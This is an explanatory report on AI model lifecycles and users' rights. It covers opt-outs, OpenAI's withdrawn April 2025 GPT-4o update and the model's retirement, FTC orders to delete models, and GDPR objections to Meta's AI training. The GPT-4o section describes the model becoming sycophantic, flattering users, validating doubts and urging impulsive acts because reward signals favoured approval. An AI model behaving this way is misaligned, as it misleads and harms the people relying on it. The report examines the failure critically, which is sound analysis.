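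A refusal has to remain in effect when the system is updated or replaced. Suppose a tenant opts out of a landlord's screening software in March, and the landlord switches suppliers in June. Under California's rules, a company must stop using the technology the person refused and wait at least 12 months before asking them to reconsider. The refusal would seem to cover a retrained version of the same product. It is less certain to cover another supplier's product, unless the tenant refused all such uses at once. The landlord could remove the doubt by recording that the tenant refused "automated tenant screening" rather than a named product.

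People who did not refuse have a related problem. A tenant may have read the notice for version 1 and not opted out because the software checked only her income and references. If version 2 also analyses her spending, her earlier choice does not show that she would accept that. The landlord should give her a new notice and a new chance to opt out before using version 2 on her next application. A material change that requires the landlord to revise its risk assessment would be a sensible trigger for the new notice, as long as the notice came before the update and not 45 days after it.

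## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn and a model retired

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, without notifying users beforehand. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI provided ChatGPT to them directly, not through a hospital or employer, so it alone decided what to test, when to release the update and what to tell them.

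The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August it removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, brought it back after protests, and then retired it in February 2026.

### How the update passed its tests

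OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. For each one, it fine-tuned the model on good example responses and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

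The April update added fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while new signals based on users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the total weight of the new signals, each answer's score is:

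Score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × new signals

| Weight of new signals | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% (one change) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% (two changes together) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When a developer tests either change alone, the candid answer scores higher. Combining the changes gives the new signals more than a third of the weight, which is enough for the flattering answer to score higher.

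The updated model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the scores, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

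The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ratings collected over a few days don't measure whether users later regret a decision the chatbot encouraged.

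OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it had recognized the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because it ran the service itself and still had the earlier version.

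The developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI is unusually frank about its mistakes in the longer explanation, but this is still the company's own account.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It also promised users a choice of default personalities, which it had delivered by January 2026, when it described styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026).

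OpenAI also began testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o, gives scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the tests relied on the same scoring method, some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic.

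The evidence from 2026 is less direct, because the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) give no separate score for sycophancy. They do cover emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, which OpenAI had added to its standard pre-release review by November 2025. In long conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than its predecessor, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test differed.

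As in April 2025, one source of evidence indicated a problem, but the user trials were reassuring. This time OpenAI had a relevant test and published the results. But a decline that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Imvaria had to show that its update to Fibresolve was no more than a fixed margin worse than the old version, but OpenAI stated no such margin for emotional reliance.

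OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the company now has alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. The results it highlights concern whether the model respects security limits and stays within its authorised tasks, not whether it flatters users. The card also reports better results on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI has widened its testing, but these documents don't establish that sycophancy alone would now stop a release.

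OpenAI's record on announcing updates has improved. When it updated the default model on 3 October 2025, it published a comparison with the August version, but only after the update was in use. The next month it disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on a mental-health test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced changes to tone and conversational flow, the kind of update the company had released without an announcement a year earlier.

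### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It also removed several other models, which VentureBeat says caused widespread confusion and disrupted people's work. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

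In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users who chose GPT-4o could therefore no longer be sure that it would answer them.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had the personality and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it understates demand, because most people could not choose the model. If one user in 20 had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. This would still be a small minority, but it could include a great many people.

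Users' existing conversations moved to newer models by default. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular tasks, also moved automatically. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that OpenAI said it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's users.

### Attachment and loss

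*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for instance for work. Some users had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building their working methods around them. Others had named their companion and believed it could not exist on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

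Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into public protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% did. Lai found no similar link with expressions of grief. The result is plausible but partly built into the categories, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to one.

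*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English posts from the first 48 hours after the removal.

Wu collected 61,846 posts written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai's explanation is that people who identify their companion with one model don't believe they can take it elsewhere, so they can only press the company to bring it back.

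These studies describe people who had joined a protest. Lai's used posts from 381 accounts and Wu's used posts from 6,270, so the studies can't show how common such attachment was among hundreds of millions of users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. But the two can go together. A writer may miss GPT-4o as a companion and also be right that its replacement is worse at helping with her novel.

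### Whether users should have had a say

The users' case is that they had agreed to use, and often paid for, a system with a particular character, and OpenAI replaced it without asking them. Those who objected could leave, but the work they had put into the old model might not transfer to a competitor's. Other remedies for affected people don't fit this situation. Users had no automated decision to refuse, and opting out of having their chats used for training doesn't affect which model answers.

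OpenAI could reply that people sign up for ChatGPT, a service that has always changed, and that nobody can expect a company to run every old model forever. OpenAI said that retiring models lets it concentrate on those most people use. This seems enough reason to retire a model eventually, but it doesn't justify removing one without warning.

A provider may also have to withdraw a harmful model even if its users object. People who depend on a sycophantic chatbot may be the least willing to give it up. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Giving users a veto might therefore make the most harmful version of a model the hardest to remove.

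The safety evidence only partly supported removing GPT-4o. Even after OpenAI withdrew the April update, GPT-4o scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as the main GPT-5 model. But the GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. After removing GPT-4o in August, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it for six more months. OpenAI's retirement notice gave usage and product improvements as the reasons and did not mention safety. It would be hard to argue that an emergency justified the way OpenAI removed the model in August.

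Switching models during sensitive conversations was a narrower response, because it left GPT-4o available for other uses. But it overrode the user's choice of model when an attached user would care most. OpenAI could have reduced this conflict by telling users about each switch as it happened and explaining why.

Attachment is also a reason for more notice, because someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support may be harmed by losing it suddenly. Lai recommends planning for a model's retirement, with archives, optional access to the old version for a time, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. In an emergency, the provider could skip the notice period as long as it said what the danger was.

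### Who can choose a version

How much control people have over which version they use depends mainly on whether they are developers or ordinary users. Developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface) and can choose a dated version, such as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024. Ordinary users choose from the models ChatGPT offers at the time, and OpenAI can update a model without changing its name.

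| | Fixed versions | Last access to GPT-4o for text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT users | No | 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | No | 3 April 2026, within custom GPTs |
| Developers | Yes | 14 January 2027, after three months' notice |

Organisations also get extra time in other cases. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says these customers can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period.

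OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI allows exceptions for safety or compliance. It gave six months' notice for the original GPT-5, but only three for the last two dated GPT-4o text versions, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would be retired on 14 January 2027. This appears to fall short of the six-month promise, unless OpenAI counts these versions as specialised or had a safety or compliance reason that it did not state.

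OpenAI eventually shuts down fixed versions of its models, along with the copies developers have fine-tuned from them. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer objected to losing fine-tuned models that had taken a disproportionate amount of time to adjust. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. Ordinary users could do this only while ChatGPT offered both models, and few have a set of test questions ready.

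OpenAI could give consumers more control without keeping every version running. It could show the exact version and date beside each answer, let people try a replacement alongside the old model, and offer them the same three months' notice that developers of specialised models get. The version label matters most, because without it a user who notices a change can't tell whether the model, the system prompt or the routing caused it.

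### Measuring changes from outside

Independent researchers have tried to track such changes since ChatGPT's early days. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. In one test, the models had to say whether given numbers were prime. GPT-4 was almost always right in March and almost always wrong in June. Many people took this as proof that it had become less capable.

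The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. If one version answered "prime" to everything and the next answered "not prime" to everything, the score would fall from 100% to zero.

| Test | Always "prime" | Always "not prime" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 100% correct | 0% correct |
| 500 prime and 500 non-prime numbers | 50% correct | 50% correct |

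Neither version can recognise a prime number, although the first test suggests a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that the test did not show a loss of ability. They were right about the test, but a change in behaviour can matter just as much to users as a loss of ability. Software that worked with the old answers may fail with the new ones. In April 2025, GPT-4o became harmful without necessarily becoming less capable.

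Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make their comparison because OpenAI offered fixed versions from both months. According to the dates listed in the forum thread, OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October, so other researchers can no longer repeat the test through the standard API.

The GPT-4o that people used in 2025 is even harder to study. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to include that month's improvements in a dated version, but Wu reports that the latest dated version is still the one from November 2024. Developers could use the newer model only under a name that always pointed to the current version, and OpenAI ended that access on 17 February 2026. Researchers therefore have no fixed copy they can use to check OpenAI's account of the April update or users' claims about what they lost in August.

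OpenAI's own comparisons have a related weakness. The company warns in its system cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Using the latest versions is reasonable for comparing a new release with what people currently use, but it makes a model's history harder to follow unless each score is labelled with its version.

The retirements also affect research on other subjects. Wu sorted the #keep4o posts into categories using GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI sometimes lets developers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. It could offer independent researchers similar access to the versions that most people used, including harmful ones that should not stay in ChatGPT.

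## American orders to delete models trained on misused data

OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered other companies to delete models built from improperly obtained data. Lawyers call such an order "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. An early order concerned Ever, a photo storage app from the Californian company Everalbum.

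In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group a user's photos by the people in them. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it, but that it switched the feature on automatically. Most users could not turn it off until April 2019.

Everalbum also used the photos to develop its own technology. According to the FTC's complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four training sets. It used the technology it developed with one of these sets for Friends and for the face recognition it sold to businesses, though it did not give those businesses the photos.

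Everalbum told some users who asked about closing their accounts that this would permanently delete their photos. The FTC alleged that, until at least October 2019, the company kept the photos of everyone who had deactivated an account. It excluded those photos when it compiled training sets, but a user's face could already be in a set compiled before she closed her account.

### What Everalbum had to delete

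Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires three deletions.

| What Everalbum had to delete | Whose data it came from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe a face | Users who had not expressly consented by the deadline | 90 days |
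| "Affected Work Product" | Any user of the Ever app | 90 days |

"Affected Work Product" meant any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users, including pictures of their faces. Under that wording, the company had to destroy a model even if it had used only one user's photo to develop it. If a user consented before the deadline, the company could keep her face embedding but still had to destroy the model.

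Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law required it to keep, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it once the duty ended. This exception matters because people who sue over a model's decisions may need the version that made them. The company also had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report after a year, and the FTC could demand records and interview staff. The order did not require an outside expert to check the company's computers, so the main safeguard was the threat of prosecution for lying.

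By then the deletion probably did the company little harm. It had closed Ever in 2020 and now traded as Paravision. In September 2020, eight months before the order became final, it released a new model that used no Ever users' data, according to the statement it gave for Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, Paravision said its face recognition business had outcompeted providers of all sizes. The order did not take away the customers and experience the company had gained with the old models.

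### From deceptive collection to harmful use

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had collected information on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app whose users were told it collected nothing identifiable. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) recounts that the FTC ordered the firm to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from them. The order had little practical effect, because Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not contest it.

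Everalbum was the first working business ordered to delete models trained on misused data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the order an "important course correction". He pointed out that the FTC had previously let companies that had broken data protection law keep algorithms that owed much of their value to the misused data.

In 2022 the FTC used this remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app tracked the weight of children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW had to destroy any models developed with children's data, although the FTC had not alleged that WW had trained any.

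In December 2023, the FTC announced a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition technology, which it had bought from two vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or monitored its errors afterwards. The system matched a Black woman to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match.

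The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. It also made the company delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models derived from them, and tell anyone who had received the images to do the same. The FTC had not alleged that Rite Aid collected the images illegally, so it was using the remedy beyond its original purpose. But the order covered the vendors' models only if they had been trained on Rite Aid's images, so the model that made the false matches might not have been deleted.

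### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, a face recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for a "HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, with information about their location and demographics. Clarifai paid nothing, and no contract limited what it could do with the data.

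OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and users had no chance to opt out. When some asked about Clarifai, OkCupid denied releasing their information. The FTC began investigating after a New York Times article in 2019 and had to go to court to get information from OkCupid. It announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026.

Clarifai deleted its models, but the settlement did not require it to, which is why reports of the outcome can seem to conflict. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which needed a judge's signature to take effect, bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not order anyone to delete data or models or to pay anything, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

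Clarifai told the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also destroyed any models it had built with the data and had never passed the data to anyone else. Reuters saw the certificate Clarifai sent to the FTC, but relied on Trahan's office for its account of the models' deletion. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

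Trahan welcomed the deletion but said the FTC should never have settled for less. The FTC could not have fined OkCupid for these violations, but the Rite Aid settlement shows that it could have sought more, such as a settlement requiring OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and any models trained on them, and to report Clarifai's answer. Lee notes that it is unclear what happens if a third party refuses such a request. Even so, the FTC would have had a formal answer about the models, and a refusal might have given it grounds to investigate Clarifai.

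### When destroying a model fits the wrong

Lee argues that regulators and campaigners use one name for two remedies. The first destroys a model because of how somebody obtained its training data, and the second because its use does harm. The first fits Cambridge Analytica, because it deceived people to get the data for its voter profiles. Lee's example of the second is a recruitment tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected for particular terms but could not rule out that it would find other ways to discriminate. The tool had only one plausible use, so deleting it did not deprive anyone of a harmless use.

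By the same reasoning, deletion was a poor fit for Rite Aid. Although 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, the company had installed the system mostly in areas where they were not, so even a perfectly accurate system would have put non-white customers under more surveillance. Rite Aid also did not develop models, so it lost almost nothing by having to delete them. The five-year ban dealt with the problem more directly.

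Clarifai's models are closer to the Cambridge Analytica case, because Clarifai wanted the photos for training. But OkCupid broke the promise and Clarifai had the models. Lee warns that deletion often misses the wrongdoer and burdens somebody else. That matters less than usual here, because Clarifai had asked for the data and OkCupid's founders would have borne part of any loss to Clarifai if they still owned shares.

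Deletion can also be out of proportion to the wrong. Suppose two companies each train a model on 10 million photos and reach 98% accuracy. One took 9 million of its photos without permission and would have reached only 85% without them. The other took 100,000 and would have reached 97.9% without them. An order worded like Everalbum's would destroy both models. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deletion is likely to be disproportionate in several situations, such as the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. He calls the current approach a "no bad bytes" rule and would first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data.

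The amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Lee cites a legal assistant made by fine-tuning GPT-4 on about 30,000 legal questions. The questions were a tiny fraction of all the training data, but probably gave the product most of its value to lawyers. If the developer had obtained them illegally, it might be fair to destroy the fine-tuned model and leave GPT-4 intact.

The law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed both scholars' work for the legal journal Jotwell, objects that valuing the data could undo a main advantage of deletion. Privacy cases often fail because nobody can put a price on the harm, but a court can order deletion without one. Her objection is strongest in close cases, but a court could tell the two companies in the example apart without an exact figure.

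An order like Everalbum's also lets the company train a replacement on lawful data. The burden is therefore the retraining, any lost accuracy and the interruption to customers. That burden may be modest for a small face recognition model but enormous for a large language model, even if the wrong was minor. Thousands of businesses may have built products on a large model, and Lee points out that they would lose a component through no fault of their own. A court could reduce the damage by setting a deadline that leaves time to train a replacement, though the company would keep profiting from the old model until then.

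### What deletion does for someone who withdraws consent

Deleting a model has two advantages over most remedies for the people whose data a company misused. The company loses what it wanted their data for, so it cannot delete the data and keep the benefit. Deletion is also technically simple, because when the whole model is removed, nobody has to separate one person's influence from everyone else's, as machine unlearning tries to do.

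The FTC acts because a company has broken the law, and a user who withdraws consent does not create a violation. Suppose Everalbum had asked for consent honestly in 2017, and a user had withdrawn hers two years later. If the company had then deleted her photos as promised, the FTC would have had no deception to punish, and the company could have kept a model trained partly on her face. Model deletion is therefore mainly a remedy for people who never gave valid consent.

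Deletion also comes late. Everalbum began assembling its training sets in September 2017 and had until August 2021 to destroy the resulting models. Clarifai's deletion came more than 11 years after OkCupid transferred the photos. In both cases, journalists brought the practice to public attention. NBC News first reported on Everalbum's in 2019, as Sorenson notes in a Harvard law journal's online digest. If no reporter or regulator looks into a model, it may reach the end of its useful life before anyone objects, and deleting it then achieves little.

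Copies of a deleted model, and later models that learned from it, may also survive. The Everalbum order did not expressly require the company to recover any copies its business customers held. It is also unclear whether the order would cover a model that had learned from an older one. Suppose engineers use a model trained on misused photos to label new, lawfully obtained photos, then train a second model on those labels. The second model has never processed a user's photo, but it has inherited some of what the first one learned. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data, which seems more likely to include the second model. Clarifai said it had not shared the photos, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that models derived from them might persist elsewhere, for instance through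 licensing.

The people in the photos received no money under either settlement, and neither company had to tell them whether their faces had trained a model. Future orders could at least require this notice. They could also require the company to list every version trained on the data, every later model built with help from those versions and every customer that received a copy. A sworn statement that the company has deleted everything on such a list would be much easier to check.

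### Signs of a retreat

On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that he did not rule out any option but said a remedy had to solve the problem. They add that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require data deletion either. Deletion had been common in privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who led the FTC during the Biden administration.

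Two settlements and a conference remark are limited evidence of a new policy. The FTC introduced the deletion remedy before Khan's tenure, during President Trump's first term, and its commissioners voted unanimously for the proposed Everalbum settlement in January 2021. Still, deletion would have been a fitting remedy in the OkCupid case, and the FTC did not order it.

The remedy's legal basis is also largely untested, because the companies in the FTC cases Lee describes all agreed to it, except Cambridge Analytica, which did not contest its case. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main powers, Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, to make companies give up past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC could still use that power to order model deletion, since deletion changes what a company does in future and takes no money. Kaminski suspects that some commissioners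 promoted deletion partly to replace the financial remedies they had lost.

States and private plaintiffs can seek deletion even if the FTC does not. Texas asked for it in a 2022 suit against Meta over face recognition on Facebook, but the 2024 settlement did not include it. Several writers and artists have requested it in copyright suits against AI companies. They have a firmer legal basis than people whose photos a company misused, because American copyright law expressly lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

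## Meta and the chatbot companies: opting out of AI training

A model deletion order depends on a regulator finding that a company broke the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Europeans also have rights they can use themselves, even against a company that has broken no law. The longest-running dispute over how these rights apply to AI training concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

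A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Another basis, "legitimate interests", lets a company use data without asking if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and people's interests don't outweigh its own. People's rights depend on which basis the company chose.

| Right | When a person has it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent, Article 7(3) | The company relies on consent | Stop, though its earlier use remains lawful |
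| Objecting, Article 21 | The company relies on legitimate interests | Stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's |
| Erasure, Article 17 | After a withdrawal or a successful objection, or if the use was unlawful | Delete the data, with exceptions such as evidence for legal claims |

Meta relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training AI on users' data, according to Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI, 2025). Because Meta never asked users for consent, they have none to withdraw. To opt out, they must first learn about the training and then object.

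The default matters because most people leave settings alone. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 users respond to a notice about AI training. If Meta needed consent, it could use the data of at most 50 users. Because users have to object instead, it can use the data of at least 950.

### From the 2024 pause to the 2025 start

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train a language model on the data of adult European users. In June it told users that training would start on the 26th. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. In one complaint, noyb argued that Meta had no legal basis and had hidden a second form for objecting to the use of data that other people had posted. The Irish regulator also had concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

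The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepted that legitimate interests could justify training, but left regulators to judge each case. They should ask whether the company could manage with less personal data, and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. Mentioning AI in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they could.

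The board also suggested safeguards that could tip the balance in a company's favour. The company could wait between collecting the data and using it, to give people time to act. It could offer an unconditional opt-out from the start, which goes further than Article 21, or erase data on request even when Article 17 doesn't require it.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the company or order it to erase the data concerned. If those data cannot be erased separately, the regulator can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. But the board thinks the GDPR does not apply to operating an anonymous model, meaning one with an insignificant chance of personal data being extracted from it, deliberately or by accident. The unlawful training should then not affect the model's later use. Everalbum, by contrast, had to destroy its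 models whether or not anyone could recover a face from them. The European approach protects people from having their data exposed, but it may let a company keep what it gained from using those data.

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May, using adults' public posts, comments, photos and videos, and their conversations with Meta's AI. Meta said it would not use private messages and would "honor all objection forms", according to Fortune (2025). That promise went further than Article 21 requires, since the article lets a company refuse an objection if it has strong enough grounds. The Irish regulator let the training go ahead and told Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards worked.

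The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta had set a deadline of 27 May for objecting, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta also said that people could object at any time. The date still mattered because a late objection achieves less. Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, warned users that after May their posts might already be in training data from which nobody could remove them.

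In May noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop and raised the possibility of an EU-wide class action. Schrems argued that Meta could ask for consent instead. He estimates in The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* that agreement from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be enough for its AI to learn the EU's languages. Meta replied in court that it needed users' data to adapt its AI to regional customs. This explains why it wanted European data, but not why it needed data from everyone who didn't object. A better argument would be that volunteers differ from other users. If few older people or speakers of small languages agreed, the model might serve those groups worse.

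### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May to stop Meta from training AI on people's posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before training began, because it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which considers the ruling convincing, reports that the judges thought objecting was easy and six weeks' notice was enough.

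The court also rejected an argument based on the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across their services without consent. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, but it was not linking the two accounts of the same person.

The harder issue was sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or sexuality. The GDPR generally forbids companies to use it unless people have "manifestly made public" this information about themselves. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought a public post met this test, because users must know that anyone can read it. If the post concerned somebody else, they thought the ban applied only once that person had asked for its removal. They were unsure about this and indicated they would refer it to the EU's top court if the case went to a full trial.

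The ruling is weak authority for future cases. It followed an 11-day summary examination, and the judges gave weight to Meta's safeguards even though the company did not have to report on their effectiveness until October. In a critique summarised by FAU's *Blogged* (2025), Paulina Jo Pesch warns that researchers still understand little about the risks of such training or how well measures against them work.

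### One objection before training, one after, and one person in a photo

Suppose Meta trains a model in the summer of 2025. Anna objected on 20 May, a week before training could begin. Ben objects on 1 October. Clara has no account, but a friend has publicly posted a photo of her in hospital, with a caption about her illness.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post on Facebook | Stays until she deletes it | Stays until he deletes it | Stays unless her friend or Facebook removes it |
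| Copies held for training | Meta leaves her posts out | Meta must stop using his posts and, in principle, erase these copies | Meta can include the photo unless her friend or Clara objects |
| The 2025 model | Has not learned from her own posts | Has already learned from his posts | Has learned from the photo unless an objection came in time |
| The next model | Meta leaves her posts out | Meta leaves his posts out, but some of their influence may remain | Meta leaves the photo out only if someone has objected |

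Anna gets nearly everything she asked for, but her objection covers only what she posted herself, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out. If a friend quotes her or posts her picture, she needs to use the separate form.

Ben's position depends on whether the 2025 model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR gives him no claim over it. If someone could extract his data from it, he could argue that his right to erasure extends to the model, and Meta would have to retrain it, use machine unlearning or explain why it doesn't have to do either. He would also have to find out whether the model is anonymous, and Meta has most of the evidence. HmbBfDI notes that Meta also uses the data for its Llama models. Meta has released Llama models for anyone to download and cannot recall those copies.

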